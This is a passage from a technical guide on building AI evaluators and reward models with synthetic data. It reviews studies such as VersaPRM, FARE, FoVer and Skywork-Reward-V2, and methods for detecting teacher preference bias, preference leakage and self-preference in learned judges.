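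These percentages also show why a team should plan a mixture by number of examples. When a human pair costs 130 times as much as a synthetic one, spending 90% of the budget on human data still buys about 14 synthetic pairs for each human one. MetricX's developers set the proportion directly and kept synthetic examples rare, which makes sense when those examples cover a few specific failures. Synthetic data that has to teach whole subjects missing from the human data will need a much larger share. In either case, the team can compare two or three proportions on its human-labelled target examples.

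### Synthesis in embedding space

A team with a small set of human-labelled pairs can also expand it without a teacher model. LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), generates new examples as lists of numbers instead of text. It starts with 1,000 human-labelled pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes each response, and its final internal state serves as the response's embedding. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding into 16 numbers and reconstruct it. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstruction gives a new embedding close to the original, and the new embedding keeps the original's preference label. A small scoring network then trains on both the real and synthetic embeddings.

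The labels come from the human pairs and stay valid as long as the noise is small compared with the difference between the two responses. Tao and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the true score difference between two synthetic embeddings is at least the original difference minus one term that grows with the noise and another that grows with the reconstruction error. The structure that the autoencoder learns also matters, since drawing new embeddings from a simple bell curve made the evaluator worse than using no synthetic data.

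To test the evaluators, the researchers had each pick the best of 16 responses and scored the choices with a stronger reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, eight times as much data from LENS raised the score from 1.43 to 2.20. A text method, in which a language model writes new responses and a reward model ranks them, raised it from 1.49 to 1.93. LENS took 0.4 hours on one processor and the text method took 5.2 hours. No people judged the selected responses, so the higher scores may not mean better answers.

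LENS is less useful when a team has no data from its target task, which is usually why teams turn to synthetic data. Its new examples are close to the old ones, so a thousand pairs about cooking will produce several thousand more about cooking but none about law. People also can't read the synthetic examples to check for mistakes. The method suits a team that already has a few hundred labelled pairs from its target task and can't afford more.

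## Testing whether synthetic data widened coverage

An evaluator usually improves when its developers add synthetic data from ten new fields. The gain may come from the new fields, from having more data of any kind, or from practice with the test's question format. Developers can distinguish these explanations with four training runs and two test sets.

Suppose a team's evaluator has learned from human-labelled chat pairs. The team prepares three extra sets of 5,000 pairs: more human-labelled chat, synthetic pairs about law alone, and synthetic pairs from ten fields that include law. It trains one evaluator on the original data and three more on the original data plus one extra set. It then tests all four on human-labelled pairs from law and from economics, a field that none of the training data covers. These results are invented:

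| Extra training data | Law | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 57% |
| 5,000 human pairs, chat | 59% | 58% |
| 5,000 synthetic pairs, law only | 70% | 57% |
| 5,000 synthetic pairs, ten fields including law | 68% | 59% |

With the ten-field data, accuracy rises from 58% to 68% on law but only from 57% to 59% on economics, so the data widened coverage but barely improved transfer. More chat data also raised economics by a point, so the variety of fields explains at most one of the two points. If the synthetic pairs had mainly taught the evaluator what exam questions look like, the law-only set would also have raised accuracy on economics, and it did not. The ten-field set did nearly as well on law as the law-only set, with about a tenth as many law pairs.

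With 400 test pairs per field, the margin of error on a difference between two evaluators is about 5 points, which is small enough to confirm the gain on law but not the one on economics. Measuring a difference to within 2 points would take about 2,300 pairs. A team that can't collect that many can still say that the transfer gain was small. It should also repeat the test with another field left out, because economics may be unusually close to one of the ten fields, such as business, or unusually far from all of them.

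Comparing equal numbers of human and synthetic examples shows which kind teaches more, but not which to buy. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 5,000 human pairs cost $6,500 and 5,000 synthetic pairs cost $50 to $100. A team choosing between them should add a run with as much synthetic data as $6,500 buys, or with enough that accuracy stops rising.

### VersaPRM: fourteen fields, all of them in training

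Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) carried out part of this design with process reward models in *VersaPRM*. For testing, they sampled 150 questions from each of the 14 fields in MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions. They dropped a few duplicates and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write solutions to each remaining question.

The baseline was majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no evaluator. An evaluator can improve on it by weighting each solution's vote by its score, which here is the process reward model's score for the solution's weakest step. If three of five solutions answer B and two answer C, majority voting picks B. But if the B solutions score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 and the C solutions score 0.9 and 0.8, the totals are 0.6 for B and 1.7 for C, so weighted voting picks C.

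The table shows how many percentage points weighted voting gained over majority voting with 16 solutions per question. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were both trained on PRM800K, a set of human labels for the steps in math solutions.

| Field | Majority voting | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
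| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| All 14 fields | 57.15% | +1.02 | +1.01 | +4.07 |

The Qwen model gained 4.80 points in mathematics and 0.34 in philosophy, or about half a question. Its gains in physics and chemistry, which involve a lot of calculation, were in between.

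To cover the other fields, the researchers took 5,750 further questions from MMLU-Pro, up to 500 per field, and had the same 8-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each. After they removed solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, 84,098 remained. The teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, looked for the first bad step in each solution. It found none in 36,935 solutions and at least one in 47,163. The researchers kept only the steps up to the first bad one.

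They checked these labels by hand on 30 questions, with one solution labelled correct and two labelled incorrect for each. They agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "incorrect" ones, and estimate that about 75% of the labels in the whole dataset are right. Because the sample is small, the true rate for "correct" labels could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

When the researchers took away the teacher's reference answer and its written definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. The 7% figure means the teacher must have objected to nearly all the solutions that the researchers considered sound. Because they removed both aids together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered more.

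VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K after further training on this data, so LlamaPRM800K is the fairest baseline. On law, VersaPRM gained 7.9 points, LlamaPRM800K gained 1.0, and the best of the mathematics-trained models, Math-Shepherd, gained 1.3. (The paper's abstract gives the 1.3 figure for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, but its results table lists 0.35 for that model.) The law test has 145 questions, so 7.9 points is 11 or 12 questions. VersaPRM gained only 1.47 points on history, although history was in the training data, so including a field doesn't guarantee much improvement.

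To test whether the data helped only because VersaPRM was trained on MMLU-Pro questions, Zeng and colleagues trained one evaluator on the mathematics part of their data and another on a random subset of the same size drawn from all the fields. The evaluator trained on the mixed subset did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. Variety therefore helped even with few examples per field. The mathematics part has at most 500 questions with 16 solutions each, so the mixed subset had at most about 570 solutions per field on average.

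All 14 test fields were also in the training data. The test questions were new, but their format and the model that wrote the solutions were the same as in training. The experiment therefore shows wider coverage and provides little evidence about transfer, although the researchers describe the result as better generalisation. The data is public, so anyone could remove the law questions, retrain, and see how much of the 7.9 points remains.

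Two other experiments show limits to what such data can add. A version built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than the Llama version, probably because it started with less knowledge of the other fields. The researchers also had the teacher insert 73,829 errors into correct solutions, such as false assumptions and contradictions of earlier steps. Adding these examples did not significantly improve performance overall, though it helped somewhat in the fields furthest from mathematics.

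### New exams in familiar fields

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reused the VersaPRM data to compare four kinds of evaluator. Two judged every step, and two judged only whether the final answer was right. In each pair, one returned a number directly and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

They also trained evaluators on one field at a time and tested them in that field. Evaluators that return a number directly did much worse than when they trained on all 14 fields. Examples from other fields therefore helped even when an evaluator had examples from its own. This looks like transfer, but the evaluators trained on one field also had far less data, which the comparison did not control for. Evaluators that reason first did only slightly worse overall, and in some fields they did better with the smaller set.

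The researchers then tested the all-field evaluators on exams from outside MMLU-Pro: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). The evaluator that reasoned first and judged only the final answer was the best or about level with the best on all three. These exams are a harder test than new MMLU-Pro questions, although the training data included science, health and law. This evaluator was more reliable, but it took more than 100 times as long per solution as the ones that return a number directly.

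The comparison also helps in judging the teacher's labels. Final-answer evaluators get their labels from the answer key, but step evaluators need someone to label the steps. In mathematics, where people labelled them, the step evaluator that returns a number beat its final-answer counterpart. Across the 14 fields, where the teacher, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled them, the two did about equally well. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy labels. When they flipped some of the human labels in the mathematics data, the accuracy of that step evaluator dropped sharply.

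A training set can also cover many subjects but lack some kinds of response, a gap that counting subjects would miss. For example, if an evaluator is trained on steps only up to the first bad one, it has no examples of a solution recovering from a mistake. In a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3% contained an error but still reached the right answer. Step evaluators did particularly badly on these solutions, and larger evaluators did worse than smaller ones.

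### FARE: two and a half million examples without a single teacher

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained judge models, called FARE, on much more varied data. The 2.5 million examples cover five forms of evaluation, including comparing two responses, grading one response and finding the first wrong step. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets with labels from people or strong models. The researchers created the rest, mainly because the existing response pairs were mostly about chat and included few hard reasoning problems.

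The researchers made the new examples without verdicts from a teacher model. For questions with an answer key, 12 models from six families wrote up to 20 responses each, which the researchers graded against the key. For requests to use software tools, a program inserted errors, such as an extra argument, into correct commands. FARE also generated its own training explanations, which the researchers filtered in the same way as for Self-Taught Evaluators. However, the smaller FARE model was first trained briefly on explanations from a larger Qwen model.

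The table compares the 20-billion-parameter FARE with gpt-oss-20B, the model it started from. On When2Call, ReasoningJudgeBench and JudgeBench, a judge gets credit only if it picks the right response in both orders of the pair, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Test | What the judge has to do | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call | Decide whether a tool was needed | 61.3 | 76.7 | 15.3 |
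| ProcessBench | Find the first error in a mathematics solution | 73.9 | 84.4 | 10.5 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | Compare answers to varied reasoning questions | 50.5 | 57.1 | 6.5 |
| JudgeBench | Compare answers in mathematics, code, logic and knowledge | 59.4 | 64.3 | 4.9 |
| PPE Correctness | Pick the answer that the key marks as right | 71.7 | 74.4 | 2.7 |
| RM-Bench | Ignore style and judge content | 89.9 | 90.5 | 0.6 |

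The two largest gains came on tasks that the training data covered closely. The data included preference pairs from the project that produced When2Call, and step-labelled mathematics like that in ProcessBench. This pattern fits wider coverage better than it fits a general improvement in judging, but it isn't conclusive because gpt-oss-20B had little room to improve on RM-Bench.

One result comes closer to a new task. FARE-20B beat gpt-oss-20B by 11.67 points at judging the quality of test cases, the small checks that programmers write to see whether code works. Its training sources include plenty of code but none specifically about test cases. Adding 15,000 pairs from a coding dataset raised accuracy by another 10.48 points, so transfer within coding and extra coding data contributed about equally.

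Xu and colleagues did not train a version on the 1.4 million existing examples alone, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from the synthetic data. They report that the judges became more consistent as training went on. FARE-20B gave the same verdict in both orders on 82.9% of pairs, compared with 77.8% for gpt-oss-20B.

### Giving the evaluator a reference answer

Coverage matters less when the evaluator is given the right answer, because the reference supplies the knowledge of the field and the comparison is much the same across fields. Deciding whether "145 minutes" matches a reference of "2 hours 25 minutes" for a train journey takes some arithmetic but no knowledge of trains. Answers to many questions in law or medicine can also be checked against a reference without knowledge of the field.

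Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, built a 7-billion-parameter reward model on this principle. It returns a probability instead of a yes or no. They found that strong language models, given a reference answer, agree closely with people about whether an answer is correct, so such models could replace human annotators. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained with the reward model's scores outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times as large, by 8.6%. That figure measures the trained language model, so it is only indirect evidence of the reward model's accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, lists medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education among the fields covered.

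The approach also worked with reference answers from experts, web users and other language models, and on seven benchmarks outside the training distribution. These results are better evidence of transfer than VersaPRM's, but the task was easier. Programs that compare answers by fixed rules do poorly on free-form text, and Su and colleagues found that they could even get worse as the training data grew more varied.

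The FARE results suggest that a strong model needs little special training to match answers to references. On a difficult test of this task, gpt-oss-20B scored 83.6% before any evaluator training, and FARE-20B scored 85.1%. A rule-based checker for mathematics scored 32.5%. A team whose tasks have reference answers should therefore try an ordinary strong model with the reference in its prompt before generating synthetic data.

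### Tests on tasks unlike the training data

Few studies train an evaluator on one kind of task and test it on kinds that the training data clearly leaves out. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does so with process reward models. Its training set, FoVer-40K, contains 40,000 steps from logic problems and formal proofs, and half of the steps are wrong. Small language models wrote the steps, and two programs that check logic, Z3 and Isabelle, labelled them.

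The program labels each step of a solution by checking whether the stated premises could be true while the conclusion is false, so the labels don't depend on a teacher's opinion. Suppose a problem states that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. A solution first concludes B from A and "A implies B", then concludes C from B and "A implies B". The first step is valid because B must be true if its premises are. The second step cites the wrong rule, and its premises could be true while C is false. The program therefore labels that step as an error, even though C is true in this problem.

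The researchers then used the trained evaluators to pick the best of seven solutions to ordinary questions in English. On everyday versions of logic and mathematics problems, average scores were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the same models without this training. The evaluators also improved on tasks unlike formal proofs, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and BBH, a varied set of difficult puzzles. On the tasks furthest from the training data, they did about as well as process reward models whose labels had cost far more to produce.

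This is the most direct evidence here that training on data whose labels don't come from a teacher can improve judgment on new tasks, but it doesn't show that skill in logic carried over. The untrained models may not have been used to marking steps as correct or incorrect, and 40,000 examples from almost any field might have taught them to do it. The natural control would be to train on an equally large set of step labels from an unrelated task.

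Theory is of limited help in predicting such gains. *VeriBound* (2026) derives an upper bound on an evaluator's error on unseen tasks. The bound depends on the evaluator's training error, the accuracy of the formal labels, how much training changed the evaluator, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. To use the bound, a team would have to estimate how far the tasks differ, which it usually can't do.

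Planted errors also give mixed results. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) puts an error into one step of a correct chain of logic and recomputes every later step to follow from it, so only the changed step is invalid. The data helped evaluators choose among eight solutions to logic problems, but the paper describes the transfer to mathematics as preliminary. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), one model learns to write errors that fool the evaluator while the evaluator learns to catch them. This raised accuracy on mathematics by 3.4 points over the strongest rival, and the paper reports a gain of 5.3 points on tasks outside the training distribution. Because the errors keep changing, the evaluator may find it harder to rely on a fixed pattern, which would help it catch unfamiliar errors.

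### Human and synthetic labels on equal terms

Training data can cover a wide range of tasks without synthetic labels. Vu and colleagues (2024) trained their evaluator, FLAMe, only on human judgments. Xu and colleagues cite FLAMe and a later evaluator as evidence that training on many evaluation tasks helps an evaluator handle unseen tasks, prompts and criteria. The variety of the data may therefore matter more than who labelled it, though a team without a large stock of existing human judgments may only be able to afford that variety by using a model.

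In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison of human and synthetic labels for reward models. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and selected 26 million for training. The prompts and responses already existed, so the synthetic part was mostly checking labels. People carefully verified a small set. Several strong language models then voted on similar pairs, with the human-labelled examples in their prompts, and reward models filtered the millions of remaining pairs.

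The version built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, against 69.1% for an earlier Skywork model on the same base and 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, but the pool draws on more than 40 public collections, so it probably still covered most of the benchmarks' task types. High averages also don't establish how well these models generalise, since the Qwen version that leads RMGAP came only seventh of ten in the discrepancy competition.

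The researchers tested each kind of checking with the same starting evaluator and the same pool of unverified pairs. Adding the pairs that language models voted to keep raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while adding the pairs that passed human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs first improved their filtering by 0.9 points. The filtered sets differed in size, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of checking. In a separate experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs left the evaluator no better than before, which suggests that quantity alone did little.

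The advantage of human checking depended heavily on how the annotators worked:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added data | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and what the user wants | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed procedure | 74.2 |

Labels from people working unaided added only 0.4 points. The most helpful labels came from people who could look things up and have a model run code, but who made the final decision themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say that fully automatic checking gave unsatisfactory results, though they couldn't afford to try it at scale with the newest reasoning models. Those models have improved considerably since 2025, so the gap between automatic and human checking may now be smaller.

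Results for judge models point the other way. In Self-Taught Evaluators, judges trained on synthetic pairs were slightly more accurate on RewardBench than judges trained on human labels from HelpSteer2. Starting from a model already trained on the human labels brought no clear further benefit. But Wang, Kulikov and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8%, slightly above their best judge trained on synthetic pairs alone. The form of the evaluator thus made at least as much difference as the origin of the labels. The two datasets also had different prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

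*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) isolated the effect of the labels by training reward models from the same small PaLM 2 model on the same preference datasets, with either the original human labels or labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. Holding the prompts and responses fixed makes the comparison fair, but the synthetic labels then add no new tasks, so the design can't measure coverage. The clearest evidence at equal cost is still Banerjee and colleagues' study of chat models.

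A team can combine the two designs by having people relabel the ten-field pairs from the first example. Training one evaluator on the teacher's labels and another on the human labels, using the same 5,000 pairs, would show how much the teacher's labels reduce accuracy. The economics test would show whether human labels transfer any better. The relabelling would again cost 6,500 dollars, or more if law and the other fields need specialists. Relabelling a random 1,000 pairs and training both evaluators on only those would be cheaper but would detect only a large difference.

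## Testing whether the strong model's biases came along

Comparing an evaluator trained on the teacher's labels with one trained on human labels shows how much less accurate the first is, but not which mistakes it learned from the teacher. Mistakes that all favour one kind of response do the most harm, because they don't average out over many prompts.

An evaluator can learn from its teacher to overrate the teacher's own responses. It can learn general errors, such as favouring longer responses regardless of who wrote them. It may also pick up traits that aren't visible in the training data, such as giving in when a user objects. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these biases, and a test set that the teacher labelled can hide all of them.

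### Why the teacher can't mark the test

Suppose a team has 400 pairs with human labels, and the teacher is right on 340 of them, or 85%. The team tests two evaluators on the same pairs, with these invented results:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and teacher both right | 316 | 312 |
| Evaluator and teacher both wrong | 44 | 24 |
| Only the evaluator right | 16 | 36 |
| Only the teacher right | 24 | 28 |
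| Accuracy by human labels | 83% | 87% |
| Agreement with the teacher | 90% | 84% |

Evaluator A shares 44 of the teacher's 60 errors. If the team tests A against the teacher's labels, those 44 errors count as correct, and the 16 pairs where A is right and the teacher is wrong count as errors. A would therefore score 6 points higher than B, although B is the better evaluator. Adding more pairs with the teacher's labels would only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking.

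*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same problem when models graded other models' answers to questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It overstated accuracy most for models from its own provider or family. Judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves.

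Using a different strong model to mark the test helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with another type of judge from two vendors. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and their errors overlapped. They may have read the rubrics too literally or learned similar habits in training, and the human raters also disagreed among themselves. The data weren't enough to separate these causes. The safest labels for a bias test therefore come from people, an answer key or how the pair was constructed.

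### A liking for the teacher's responses

Strong models tend to rate their own responses too highly. When such a model labels pairs that include its own responses, an evaluator trained on those labels can learn the same bias. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this teacher preference bias and define it as choosing the teacher's response much more often than that response is better.

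To test whether the teacher's biases carried over, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on judgments from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Both teachers judged the same pairs of responses, including some by GPT-4, from two existing datasets, AutoJ-pairwise and Preference Collection. The researchers then tested the trained judges on two sets of human preferences, MT-Bench and Arena-Human. They also used part of a third set, OffsetBias, choosing only pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse response.

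| Training pairs | Teacher | MT-Bench | Arena-Human | OffsetBias, worse response by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-4 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 68.1% | 53.8% | 31.4% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 73.4% | 58.5% | 25.3% |

Evaluators trained with GPT-4 as the teacher did better on the ordinary tests but worse on OffsetBias than those trained with the other teacher. A team that tested only on MT-Bench would have seen a gain of up to 5 points and missed a loss of 6 to 9 points on OffsetBias.

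The bias could come from the teacher's labels or from its written reasons. To separate the two, the researchers kept only the training pairs on which both teachers had chosen the same response, so that the judges differed only in the reasons they learned from. The GPT-4-trained judge was still less accurate on OffsetBias than the GPT-3.5-trained one. Liu, Li and colleagues write that this gap is smaller than the original one, and conclude that labels and reasons both contribute. The gap did shrink for AutoJ-pairwise, from 8.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but it grew for Preference Collection, from 6.1 to 7.3. So the reasons alone can pass on the bias, but it's unclear how much the labels add.

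One published example suggests how a judge can pick up a strong model's biases. In its reasons, GPT-4 praised depth, citations and informativeness, which are typical of its own writing. The judge trained on those reasons then preferred a vivid, knowledgeable response that was off topic.

However, the OffsetBias scores can't establish that authorship was the cause. The dataset's bad responses came from giving GPT-4 misleading instructions or asking it for factual errors, and they read well despite their faults. The Mistral model scored only 32.2% on these pairs before any training as a judge, so it already tended to prefer the bad responses. The GPT-4-trained judge may have learned to value polish in general, which would produce the same scores. A judge trained on labels and reasons from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 36.0%. This fits either explanation, since Qwen is both unrelated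 to GPT-4 and less polished. A cleaner test would give the same misleading instructions to several models and check whether the GPT-4-trained judge does worst on GPT-4's responses. The same paper also proposes a remedy, AGDe-Judge, in which a second model helps correct the teacher's labels and reasons.

### Preference leakage

A strong model can overrate other models trained on its outputs, and an evaluator trained on its labels may do the same. Suppose a team trains its evaluator on GPT-4o's labels and then compares two chat models, one of which was trained on GPT-4o's answers. That chat model writes somewhat like GPT-4o, so the evaluator may overrate it.

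Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) study the general case in *Preference Leakage*. They use the term for inflated scores that a judge gives a model because the judge is related to the generator of that model's training data. The judge and the generator may be the same model, belong to the same family, or be linked by inheritance, meaning that one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs. An evaluator trained on a teacher's data therefore inherits from the teacher.

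In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, two sets of chat prompts. Write $w_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*. The preference leakage score for models *i* and *j* is then

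$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-w_{ij}}{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}+\frac{w_{jj}-w_{ji}}{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 40%. Each fraction is 20/100, so the score is 20%. When the students are about evenly matched, as here, the score is the difference between the win rates that the two judges give the same student.

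With Mistral-7B as the student, the pair GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%, and Llama and Gemini scored 16.4%. Both scores were slightly higher with Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o and Llama scored only −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. These low scores don't prove that neither judge favoured its own student, because the score only compares the two judges with each other, and two judges with the same tastes would also score near zero. A judge from another company may share those tastes, so it isn't necessarily an independent check.

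Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge and the generator were related, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students:

| Relation between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers to other prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
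| Same family, older generation (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Passing the preferences through an intermediate model therefore weakened them very little. In these tests the generator had learned from the judge. The researchers didn't test the usual case for a learned evaluator, in which the judge has learned from the generator.

Leakage was 23.6% in students that copied the generator's answers, compared with 5.2% in students trained with DPO on the generator's preferences between existing responses. Leakage also rose with the generator's share of the training data, and there was no share below which it disappeared.

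The judges didn't recognise their students' writing. When asked whether a related student had written a response, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, though a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. In a later run, rewriting the responses to remove their style lowered the favouritism score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Asking a judge whether it recognises a response is therefore a poor test for favouritism, and restyling the responses is a better one.

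### Telling favouritism from quality

A strong teacher's responses are often better, so an evaluator that picks them in 70% of pairs may not be biased. The team needs to know how often those responses really are better. Two methods from 2025 try to account for this difference in quality. Both measure models that judge their own responses, but the same calculations work for an evaluator that judges its teacher's responses.

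*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) scores a judge's favouritism as the win rate it gives its own responses minus the win rate that a panel of three other models gives them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own responses a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's score was −2.2. Llama as judge gave Qwen's responses 50.0%, so a comparison with Llama's judgment alone would have suggested mild favouritism by Qwen. With 500 prompts, a difference of 2.2 points could be chance, and the safe conclusion is that Qwen showed no measurable favouritism in this comparison. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B also scored close to zero (0.2), while its pretrained version scored 25.6.

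The panel's members can share mistakes of their own. On 100 prompts, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%).

A more serious weakness is that random errors change the score. If a weak model's responses deserve to win 10% of the time but the model judges by guessing, it will pick them 50% of the time and appear to have a self-preference of 40 points. The largest score in the paper, 41.7, belongs to a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters, whose responses competed with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Much of that score probably reflects guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-preference, but part of that difference could arise because larger models guess less.

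When the teacher is strong, random errors instead lower the share of pairs in which the evaluator chooses the teacher's response, which can hide favouritism. Suppose people compare the teacher's responses with another model's on 200 prompts and prefer the teacher's on 120. An evaluator that errs on 20% of pairs, without favouring either model, will choose the teacher's response on 96 of those 120 pairs and on 16 of the other 80. That makes 112 pairs, or 56%, compared with 60% for people, so the evaluator seems biased against the teacher even though it isn't.

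It is better to count errors separately in each direction. Li and colleagues do this with a measure they call error bias:

$$\frac{\text{wrong choices of the teacher}}{\text{pairs the other model should win}}-\frac{\text{wrong choices of the other model}}{\text{pairs the teacher should win}}$$

They apply it to responses from a judge's related students, but it also works for the teacher's own responses. For the evaluator above, both fractions are 20%, so the error bias is 0. If another evaluator wrongly chooses the teacher in 28 of 80 pairs and wrongly rejects it in 18 of 120, its error bias is 35% − 15% = 20 points, though it chooses the teacher on 65% of all pairs, only 5 points more than people do. The researchers found an error bias of 17.8 points on real pairs with human labels in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna.

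An evaluator that doesn't favor the better model can still make more errors when that model loses, because those losses are often narrow, and both people and evaluators find narrow cases harder to judge. The team should therefore compare the result with that of an evaluator with a different teacher.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, from August of that year, use regression to account for how good each response was. In the following equation, $\tilde S$ is a judge's score for a response and *S* is the average score from human raters:

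$$\tilde S=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,[\text{own response}]+\lambda\,[\text{same family}]+\eta_d+\epsilon$$

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise. δ<sub>*j*</sub> accounts for how lenient or strict the judge is, and η<sub>*d*</sub> for differences between criteria such as completeness and conciseness. The slope β<sub>*j*</sub> measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. γ<sub>*j*</sub> is the bonus that the judge gives its own responses, and λ is the bonus it gives those of other models in its family. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so a response of quality 0.5 scores 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. A judge that scored at random would have a slope of about zero and no bonus, so its guesses wouldn't be counted as favouritism.

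The researchers applied it to 5,364 responses from nine models, with three human raters per response. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses a bonus, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave almost none. Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models. The average scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the bonus.

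Noise in the human scores can create a false bonus. Agreement between the raters was low on some criteria. If their average misses part of what makes a strong model's responses better, the regression will count that part as favouritism. This might explain why the bonus appeared mainly in strong judges. Replacing the human scores with scores from judges outside the family under test gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely, though models from different families could share preferences that people don't have.

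The team can adapt the method to a learned evaluator by replacing "own response" with "teacher's response" and "same family" with "model related to the teacher". Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that the method extends to other biases, given unaffected responses to compare with and a trusted reference score.

### Errors that don't depend on the author

A strong model that overrates long answers will do so whoever wrote them, and the evaluator may learn to do the same. Measuring the evaluator's preference for length isn't enough to show that it came from the strong model, because it could also come from the evaluator's base model or from the prompts and responses in the training data.

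The evaluator trained on human labels for the same pairs can serve as a control if both evaluators started from the same base model. Suppose human labels favour the shorter response in 200 test pairs. The teacher wrongly picks the longer one in 34% of them, the evaluator trained on the teacher's labels in 36%, and the control in 18%. The teacher's labels then account for about half of that evaluator's errors on these pairs. If the control were also wrong on 36%, changing the teacher probably wouldn't help.

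Another test is whether the evaluator and the teacher are wrong on the same pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.34 × 0.36 = 12% of the pairs, or 24 of the 200. An overlap of 50 would be far above that. But some pairs are hard for any evaluator, so the overlap should be compared with the one between the teacher and the control, adjusted for the control's lower error rate.

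Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer responses higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Editing one feature at a time, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, gives better evidence of an error. The commercial models in their study chose flattery too often, so flattery should be one of the first features a team tests.

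### Traits that leave no visible trace

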